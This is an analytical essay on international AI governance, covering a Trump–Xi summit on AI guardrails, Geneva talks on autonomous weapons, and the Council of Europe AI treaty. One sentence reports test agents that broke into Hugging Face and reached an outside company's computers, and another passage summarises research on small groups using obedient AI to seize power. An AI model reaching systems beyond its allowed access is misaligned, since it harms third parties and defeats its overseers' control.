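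Trump and Xi met on 19 November, so the AI exchange due that month took place at least between the leaders. Reports of the summit do not mention a separate meeting of AI officials or agreed testing methods. Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* reported that Trump wanted wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but found no major breakthrough.

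The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But the evidence for this agreement is Bessent's description, while the Chinese statements used the general phrase about human control. The words "major" and "involved" are also very vague. A drone strike on a single vehicle might not count as major, and an officer who approves a machine's targets out of habit is still involved.

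Trump announced the joint guardrails in the White House briefing room that same day. He joked that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ noted that nobody has said what the guardrails will cover, when officials will negotiate them or how they will apply in the two countries. At the time, Trump was dealing with growing technology outages at home and had replaced the White House cyber director because of them. Voters from both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre construction. He therefore had domestic reasons to look concerned about AI, which make the announcement easier to believe but also mean that he risked less politically by making it.

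The dispute over chips continued throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

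Bessent saw no conflict between military safeguards and competition. He has a point, since rivals can keep humans in command without sharing technology. Cooperation on frontier models is harder to separate from the chip dispute, because a country with more computing power can train and test more models. Each government will judge a proposed limit partly by whether it preserves the other's advantage.

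### Companies, Congress and employees

In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. Their support is unusually useful to anyone seeking an agreement, because they would bear much of the burden. They also need the government's help, since competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down could face an antitrust case. Yet Amodei, Musk and a representative of OpenAI signed a White House accord that does not mention the pace of development. Either they could not persuade Trump to include it or they decided not to insist.

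Their request does not mean they support a deal on Chinese terms either. Amodei has long argued for strict limits on chip exports to China. A larger American lead would give his company time to slow down without falling behind, but Chinese negotiators would have little reason to accept an agreement that made the lead permanent.

Employees of AI companies have also written a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Skilled researchers are expensive to replace, so these companies have to listen to their staff more than most do. But Chinese employees would risk much more than their careers if they campaigned against national policy, so the letter, like the Pope's appeals, puts pressure mainly on the American side.

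Members of Congress want more safety rules than Trump does, but many of them also want a harder line on China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. Since 2011, Congress has barred the White House science office, which Kratsios runs, from working bilaterally with China unless officials certify that no sensitive technology or information will pass to China. The Treasury can lead the dialogue without breaking that rule, but some of the people who know most about AI policy would need that certification to join.

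### How far an agreement could go

After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, judged that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He argued that neither country wants to freeze the race because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. In Shenzhen, Trump made a promise he had refused to make in September, which partly contradicts McGuire's view. McGuire will have been right, however, if officials never turn that promise into specific commitments.

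There is better evidence that the United States and China could reach some kinds of agreement than others. Both governments have accepted that humans should control nuclear decisions, that they need to talk about AI risks, and that they should have a channel for incidents. They also have an obvious common interest in stopping terrorists and escaped AI agents. An agreement on these matters would not require either country to give up models or chips, or to delay development. Neither has offered to slow its leading developers, open their laboratories to the other, or accept a body with the power to impose either measure.

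Personal diplomacy is helping for now. Trump and Xi have met three times this year, and Trump told Xi that as long as they are both in charge "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But an understanding between two men can end when one of them leaves office or changes his mind. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new dispute over chips or minerals could also interrupt the AI talks.

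They expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami later in December. Their officials could begin to define the joint guardrails there by agreeing which incidents require a warning, how quickly each side must send it and who will respond.

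## The talks on a treaty against autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, 128 states ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They will spend two more years working on "an instrument" and decide later whether it should be binding. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014, longer than any other question about human control of AI. The subject is also narrower than frontier AI, and a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is easier to describe than a dangerous general-purpose model.

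### The convention and its consensus rule

The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States choose which protocols to accept, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol.

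The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a text. The rule gives military powers a reason to take part, since nobody can outvote them, and a protocol they accept will restrain the armies that matter most. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. But the parties have not adopted a new law restricting weapons in 30 years, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Their only protocol since the laser ban, adopted in 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

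The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite its name, most of the speakers are diplomats, and the group also works by consensus. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, the parties failed to agree on steps towards new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, blamed a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, for holding the majority "hostage".

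In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The convention's parties responded by giving the expert group until 2026 to do its work, but that work did not include negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized this decision. The group was to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It met formally for ten days a year.

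### The votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table shows the votes on their resolutions in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
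| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States supported the 2023 resolution but has voted against later ones since Trump returned to office. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained this year. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes a French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

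The first resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, while the 2026 text called for negotiations. Support for a treaty is weaker than the 163 votes suggest, because the states asked for an "instrument", which could be a political declaration, and the resolution is not binding. In the Geneva talks, 76 states had called for negotiations by September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a little over half of its members.

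### The draft and the September cuts

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the talks around a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. Under the text's two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The proposed prohibitions rested on international humanitarian law, the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would not use an autonomous weapon whose effects they could not limit as that law requires, or aim one at civilians. Both acts are already illegal with any weapon. A further paragraph would have added to existing law by having states refrain from making, stockpiling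 or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for a few kept for training and developing defences.

The restrictions were for weapons that an army could use lawfully. The expert group had already listed the main restrictions in its 2023 report, such as limits on the types of target, how long a weapon operates and the area it covers. States would also review each weapon's legality and train the people who use it.

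On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing. According to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without such a paragraph, a government could build and export an unlawful weapon and leave legal responsibility to whoever fired it.

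Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others later insisted on further cuts to the text, removing references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would help investigators work out, for example, why a weapon struck a school. The states also narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of war, which does not cover a police force using such weapons in peacetime.

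In den Bosch stopped the clock on Friday evening, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run late without officially missing its deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday. States agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. They also agreed that using one lawfully requires control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand its likely effects. They disagreed about the report's purpose. Austria wanted it to become the basis for negotiations, while Türkiye joined the consensus but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

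### A munition and a box on the map

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. An officer might draw a box ten kilometres wide on a map, set a limit of two hours and tell the munition to attack tanks. Its software then compares camera images with stored ones and picks a tank, and the munition dives at it without anyone approving the strike.

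Under the September text, this is an autonomous weapon because the munition "is capable of" choosing and attacking a target by itself. In den Bosch put on record that the weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter. An army therefore could not avoid the definition by saying that a pilot normally steers the munition and the software takes over only when jamming cuts the radio link.

The text has an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen themselves. If the officer had watched six tanks park in an orchard and sent the munition against those six, the exception would probably apply. It does not apply to "any tank in the box", because that is a category. But an officer could make a category look like a specific group by naming "the tanks of the 4th Brigade" without knowing where they all are.

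China proposed a much narrower definition to the expert group in 2018. A weapon would have to be lethal, act without human intervention throughout the process, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn beyond what its makers expected. The munition would fall outside this definition because it attacks only tanks, and also if the officer can call it back. A ban under this definition would restrict armies very little, since few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop. China accepted the broader wording in September, but Türkiye noted that states could still interpret the text differently later. If states draft actual prohibitions, they could again disagree over which definition to use.

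### What human control of the munition requires

Whether the officer controls the munition is a separate dispute. In 2013 campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each target. For years the draft combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording satisfied more delegations but did not specify how large the box may be.

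Suppose an officer launches a munition that recognises only tanks, and an hour later a bus full of refugees stops beside a tank. The officer cannot see the bus. The ICRC is worried about this kind of attack and says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what they will hit. On a strict reading of human control, the officer can no longer judge this attack and should have chosen a smaller search area, a shorter time or a place without civilians.

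The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest to targets that are military "by nature", according to its working paper (ICRC, 2026) and public appeals. A tank is always military, but a lorry is a lawful target only while someone uses it for a military purpose, for example to carry shells, and a camera often cannot show what is under the tarpaulin. The ICRC's rule would therefore allow an autonomous munition to attack tanks under tight limits, but not lorries or soldiers.

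Türkiye interprets human control more loosely. Its delegate said states need not keep constant, direct control at every phase, and that a weapon may act within "mission parameters" that a person has authorised. Under this view, an officer who sets the box, the two hours and the target type has exercised control, though the law of war still obliges the officer to consider civilians before launch. Russia went further, saying each state should choose its own methods of control, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

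One practical argument for the looser reading is that an enemy with a jammer can disable a weapon that needs a radio link to a human, as armies in Ukraine have learned. Another is that no single limit on area suits both an empty desert and a city. But if each state judges its own limits, an officer who sends a munition over a town for a whole day can claim to have kept control as easily as one who sends it over open ground for ten minutes.

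Neither reading would cover every use of AI that worries critics. Antena 3 reported that the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The weapons used were not autonomous under the draft if an officer approved each target, however quickly, but hurried approval would not meet Pope Leo's standard.

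### The case that existing law is enough

Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and says it sees no convincing reason for new bans. It adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This second argument is a serious one, because a machine does not panic or take revenge, and a well-designed one might hit the right vehicle more often than a frightened conscript. But it supports keeping some autonomous weapons, which the two-tier approach would allow.

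Under existing law, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. The law imposes duties on states and people, and courts generally convict someone of a war crime only for intentional or reckless conduct. If a munition mistakes a school bus for a tank, the officer who used it may have meant no harm, and the programmer may have worked years earlier in another country. A new protocol could specify what officers must check before using such a weapon. Governments that oppose a protocol would have to explain how their officers can work this out from general principles.

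### The Review Conference of November 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeals for a treaty in August, ministers made their own in New York in September, and on 30 October Pope Leo encouraged states to take steps towards a ban. When the conference opened on 16 November, Guterres asked the delegates by video to start negotiating "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia stopped the proceedings that morning by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. Without an agreed agenda, delegates had to continue in informal meetings. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it, was excluded along with other non-members. On the last day, its delegation shouted at the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni.

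The participants that did negotiate were far apart on timing. The ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year, while the United States proposed five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. Antena 3 described a middle group of France, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as developing AI weapons and preferring a text without legal force. Supporters of a treaty would need the support of most of these countries even if Russia dropped its objections.

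The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused the word "negotiate". The group can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, but the parties would also have to accept this by consensus.

Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, but diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The Americans also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that week. The United States may have gained most from the outcome, since it avoided a treaty mandate and let Russia take most of the criticism.

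Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that the group has moved on from listing elements to drafting an instrument, and it has a deadline. But Russia objected to the verb "negotiate" because it would have implied that states intended to reach a legal agreement, and after twelve years of talks, states still have not said that they do.

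### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters could negotiate somewhere else. Stop Killer Robots had already urged states to begin talks immediately with all who were willing, and 42 states said in 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiations. After the conference, the ICRC told governments they must find a way to deliver what 163 states had voted for. A sympathetic government could hold its own conference, as Canada did for landmines, or the General Assembly could convene one under rules that allow voting.

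Norway used the first method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. In November 2006 the parties to the convention failed to agree on negotiations. Norway opened separate talks three months later, and 94 states signed a ban in Oslo in December 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, both fired them after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States, also outside the treaty, sent Ukraine more of them from July 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it wanted the weapons for its own defence. The ban still affected business in countries outside it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016 after struggling to get approval for foreign sales.

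A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main powers would probably restrain armies less than the bans on cluster bombs and landmines did. Most armies already had substitutes for those weapons, but they expect autonomous weapons to become more useful as jamming spreads. European states near Russia might refuse to give up a weapon that Russia kept, just as Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine ban. The negotiators would also lack the expertise of the armies that use these systems, and might draw a line between permitted and prohibited weapons that those armies could easily dismiss.

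In return, supporters could write a clear rule and put it into force among themselves. For example, they could ban autonomous weapons that target people, refuse to export parts for them, and make it harder for allies to bring such weapons to joint operations. Other countries could join the treaty later, after a war or a change of government. The weakest version of this plan would be a broad ban that few countries with modern drones could accept. A ban on targeting people would restrict them less, because they could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and incoming missiles.

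Supporters of a treaty can open separate talks without leaving the ones in Geneva. In 2007, nine months after Norway opened its own talks on cluster munitions, the convention's parties agreed to negotiate on these weapons, which they had refused to do the year before. The United States, Russia and China later backed a weaker protocol under the convention, but about 50 states rejected it in 2011 because it would have permitted weapons that the Oslo treaty banned. The consensus rule will let supporters of a strong text on autonomous weapons block a weak one in the same way in 2028.

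## The Council of Europe treaty and the question of who decides

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, took about two years to negotiate a treaty on AI outside the military field, while the Geneva talks on weapons have gone on for twelve years without producing one. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike any of the appeals of 2026, it has democracy in its title. It is not yet in force because too few governments have ratified it.

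### What a state must do under the treaty

A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to national laws and later agreements. The Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to have measures to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, including privacy and equality. Each party must also try to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, the independence of judges or citizens' ability to form opinions freely. Its rules must provide for assessing and documenting the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, testing the systems before first use, and it must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

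Suppose a city in a country that has ratified the treaty uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit, and it rejects a family's claim. The authorities must keep relevant records about the system, give the family enough information to contest the decision and let them complain to a competent body. This is close to the remedy that Pope Leo asked for in October. But the state owes the family a remedy only to the extent that its other international obligations already require one. Hoxtell (2025) points out in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the treaty applies existing rights to AI and creates no new ones.

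The treaty's duties concerning democracy mainly protect it from AI and do much less to give voters a say over AI itself. Article 19 is the clearest provision on giving them a say. Under it, each party "shall seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion "as appropriate". A government could open an online consultation, ignore the replies and still plausibly claim to have complied.

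### Companies, national security and research

The negotiators argued most about private companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let states opt out. The United States said it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and the companies working for them, because the Biden administration had no power to promise more without Congress. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, which largely prevailed.

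Under the final text, a state must still address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures without specifying them. If the United States ratified, it could try to present the voluntary White House accord as an appropriate measure, and no international court would be responsible for deciding whether that was enough.

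States also don't have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. The positions were reversed on this point, with the United States wanting to include national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services, according to people Hoxtell interviewed. The EU's member states consider national security their own responsibility and gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The exemption is based on the assumption that security agencies will respect human rights law and democratic institutions. But a government that uses AI to find dissidents could call this national security and keep it out of the treaty's procedures.

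A further exemption covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer were in a test, but they reached an outside company's computers, so the exemption might not cover a similar attack. Even then, the treaty would apply only if the developer's government had joined it and chosen to hold its companies to these principles.

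Campaigners warned during the negotiations that these concessions would make the treaty little more than symbolic. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* described the rule on companies as a "get-out clause" and concluded that a similar effort at the UN might not produce a binding treaty. Negotiators had accepted weaker duties to attract more members. The United States signed, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under Trump. If it does not, the other parties will be left with a treaty that was weakened partly to secure American membership.

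### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Twenty countries and the EU have signed the treaty. Albania was the latest, on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen of the countries are members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only one, from the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved the treaty in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification counts as only one of the five because none of its 27 countries has signed separately,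 and it does not count toward the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada have signed both this treaty and the September call for control of frontier AI. Their four ratifications, added to the EU's, would be exactly enough to bring the treaty into force. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so if that came this month, the date would be 1 April 2027. The four governments have said they want new international institutions for AI, and by ratifying they could start one without waiting for the United States or China.

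The treaty would create a modest institution, a Conference of the Parties made up of government representatives. It would discuss how to interpret the treaty, suggest amendments and hold public hearings where appropriate. Each state would report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and would need an independent body at home to oversee compliance. The conference could not fine anyone or order a developer to stop, and a state could leave the treaty with little more than three months' notice.

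Governments may be hesitating even to ratify the treaty. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives a procedural reason and a political one. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules, and the conference could gradually develop common expectations of what the treaty requires. The article summarises an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law, but for now governments mainly use it to express support for a principle. They gain some reputation by signing, without yet taking on its main duties.

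### What leaders mean by democratic control

The September call asks only for human control, so leaders from Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan could sign it without promising their own voters anything. Türkiye, a member of the Council of Europe, signed the call but not the treaty. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI, while Leo wants wider participation. Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* quotes a passage on oversight in which he writes that communities and the organisations between citizen and state must not become "passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere".

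Burnham and Leo could disagree if an elected government wanted hospitals to use an AI system to decide which patients to treat first. For Burnham, winning the election gives the government the authority to do this. Leo would also want nurses, patients' groups and local communities to help examine the system and the values behind it. Leo's approach better protects minorities whom the majority overlooks, but it is harder to write into a treaty because somebody must decide which groups speak for a community.

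There is a good argument for leaving democracy out of the first international agreement. Elections will not matter much if people lose control of AI, and governments that cannot agree about elections can still agree to prevent that loss of control. On this view, insisting on democratic control would only delay the more urgent agreement.

Human control by itself could strengthen a dictator. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power because it would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. An AI system that reliably obeyed one leader would remove that check, and the danger would grow with the leader's control over it. An agreement on human control would therefore be safer if it also barred any official or executive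 from directing the most powerful systems alone. A one-party state might refuse this too, but it is a smaller demand than competitive elections.

### The distance from voters

Voters influence international bodies only indirectly. They elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a minister, who sends an official to a meeting abroad. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations are unlikely ever to be democratic, because citizens struggle to control even their own country's foreign policy. He thought people should see them as systems of bargaining among officials, and weigh their benefits against the loss of popular control.

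Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in negotiating the Framework Convention, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. The group's papers were classified, so campaigners could not show them to their members, and they had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Officials told Hoxtell that private drafting was faster and allowed franker discussion, and that negotiating positions had already leaked. Diplomats often need privacy to make concessions, but private drafting is an odd way to write a treaty in which states promise to discuss AI with the public. The campaigners won a few points, including a requirement in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI on rights and democracy.

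Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik replied to this kind of criticism in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), arguing that international institutions can improve democracy at home by limiting the power of special interests, protecting minorities and giving the public better information. With AI, better information may matter most. A parliament cannot supervise a developer if it does not know what the developer's models can do, and an international register of incidents could provide that information.

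Voters also have little say in the decisions that companies now make about frontier AI. A Portuguese citizen has a weak influence on what her government says at an international meeting, but none on when OpenAI releases a model. The practical choice is therefore between companies and international bodies that are both remote from voters, but an international body at least answers to governments, some of which answer to voters. Parliaments could give voters more influence by debating their governments' negotiating mandate before talks begin. In the European Parliament's vote in March, members could accept or reject the finished treaty but not change it.

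National democracy has its own limit, because a country's voters can choose a risk that falls on people elsewhere. Many supporters of democracy hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) concluded that this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone. Few people want a worldwide vote on school budgets, but the idea is less absurd for a technology whose failure could do damage in every country. No world electorate exists, so governments stand in for it.

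### Countries without a seat

Many governments have had no part in writing the rules either. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe treaty, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries, all of them rich, had taken part in every initiative, while 118, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none.

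That count is out of date as a measure of signatures, since more than 80 countries signed the New Delhi Declaration this year. Every UN member can also speak in the Global Dialogue on AI. But the count still fairly describes where governments have written the more exact commitments. The 11 states outside the Council of Europe that helped write its treaty included Mexico, Peru and Costa Rica, but none from Africa. China, India and Russia were also absent. Hoxtell concludes that this left a "legitimacy gap".

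Under Article 31 of the Council of Europe's treaty, a government that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty is in force and every existing party has agreed to invite it. It would also have to contribute to the cost of the conference. Kenya, for example, could endorse the September call immediately but cannot yet join the treaty. Officials have been trying to widen the membership. Uruguay signed in 2025, and Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and Cameroon have expressed interest in becoming observers. The Council of Europe also offers its method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights to any state, whether or not it has signed.

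Poorer countries could have useful things to add because their governments mostly buy AI systems from abroad and would notice gaps that a producer might miss, such as safety tests that work in English but not in Swahili. They also have the least capacity to recover from a serious cyberattack. A rule written without them may fail because they have no reason to enforce it, and a company could move risky work to their territory.

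An agreement that includes every state is not necessarily more democratic. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which measures democracy, estimated in its 2025 report that 72 percent of the world's people live under autocratic governments. In the UN General Assembly, those governments vote on behalf of people who did not choose them, and India's vote counts the same as Tuvalu's. An agreement among democracies alone would better represent the citizens of its member states but would exclude most of humanity. Every existing institution faces this choice, which is one reason to limit a universal agreement to dangers that people clearly want to avoid even if they did not choose their government, such as an AI-assisted epidemic.

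### Favoured companies and the fear of a world government

Some critics expect international rules to protect the companies already in the lead. Requiring every developer to pay millions for safety tests and wait months for approval would shut out a start-up in Lagos but not OpenAI. The leading companies would also supply most of the experts to any new regulator, because few people outside them understand the models.

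Governments can reduce this danger by applying the strictest duties only above a capability threshold, so that a small company with a weaker model avoids the cost. They can also pay inspectors well and limit their moves to and from the industry. The Council of Europe talks suggest another risk. Private companies had no need to capture that process, because governments had already decided to ask little of them. The companies gave little input because they realised early on that the treaty would not burden them, and their attendance fell after the working draft appeared in July 2023. American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and European ones would face the AI Act anyway.

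Leading states could also use international agreements to secure their position. Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the Council of Europe talks, even though the United States had no vote. An agreement that froze AI development at today's level would preserve the American and Chinese lead over everyone else. Other countries would have reason to refuse unless they were offered something in return, as in the bargain behind nuclear inspections.

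In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, recordings of which reached several newspapers, Peter Thiel argued that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe. Frightened people, he said, would give a world ruler the authority to stop dangerous science in exchange for "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel counted campaigners for limits on AI among the people preparing the way for the Antichrist.

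People who don't share his theology can still take the political worry seriously. Immanuel Kant, who wanted lasting peace among states, warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would end in despotism, and proposed a federation of free states instead. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that if a technology let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this might take extremely intrusive surveillance and much stronger global governance. If dangerous AI models one day ran on ordinary laptops, enforcing a ban on them could require similar measures.

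The current proposals are very far from this. The September call describes a body that would set standards and convene states, and parties can withdraw from the Council of Europe treaty. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, so inspectors would have no reason to search people's homes. Thiel also leaves out the possibility that a company or a single government could gain worldwide power through AI without any treaty. But a weak international body could grow stronger over time, so its founders would be wise to limit its subject matter in the treaty text, require a new vote after a set number of years and let courts review its decisions.

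### What people want

In surveys, most people favour international rules on AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy percent thought that AI needed regulation. Asked about different forms of regulation, 76 percent expected international laws and 69 percent expected regulation by their own government. Respondents could support several forms at once, and the question did not mention any drawbacks, such as slower access to new medicines or a rival country taking the lead.

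People are more divided about whom to trust. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how far they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own, 53 percent the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their own country and 47 percent did not.

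These figures help the case for a shared body, since neither leading AI power has the confidence of most people abroad. But Pew did not offer the UN or a new agency as an answer, so the results don't show whether people would support either. The EU's good score may be partly due to the number of European countries in the sample.

American polls show strong support for caution. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The poll published with the Pro-Human AI Declaration had similar results. Campaigners for such limits published both polls, and most respondents had probably thought little about superintelligence before they were asked about it. Neither poll shows how many Americans would accept foreign inspectors in American data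 centres.

Citizens' assemblies give people time to consider such questions. Organisers choose members by lottery, so the group roughly resembles the population, and experts with different views brief them before they deliberate. In early 2024, during its presidency of the EU, Belgium brought together 60 residents to discuss AI over three weekends. The year before, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. About half of the public's ideas matched the company's own rules. The consultation was online and lacked an assembly's long discussions, and Anthropic was free to ignore the results.

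Elected politicians can also press for answers. At the November hearing, Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed a report on AI safety that MPs had published two weeks earlier, and asked whether the laboratories would accept them. Burnham described the laboratories' own worries but did not name a company that had accepted the principles.

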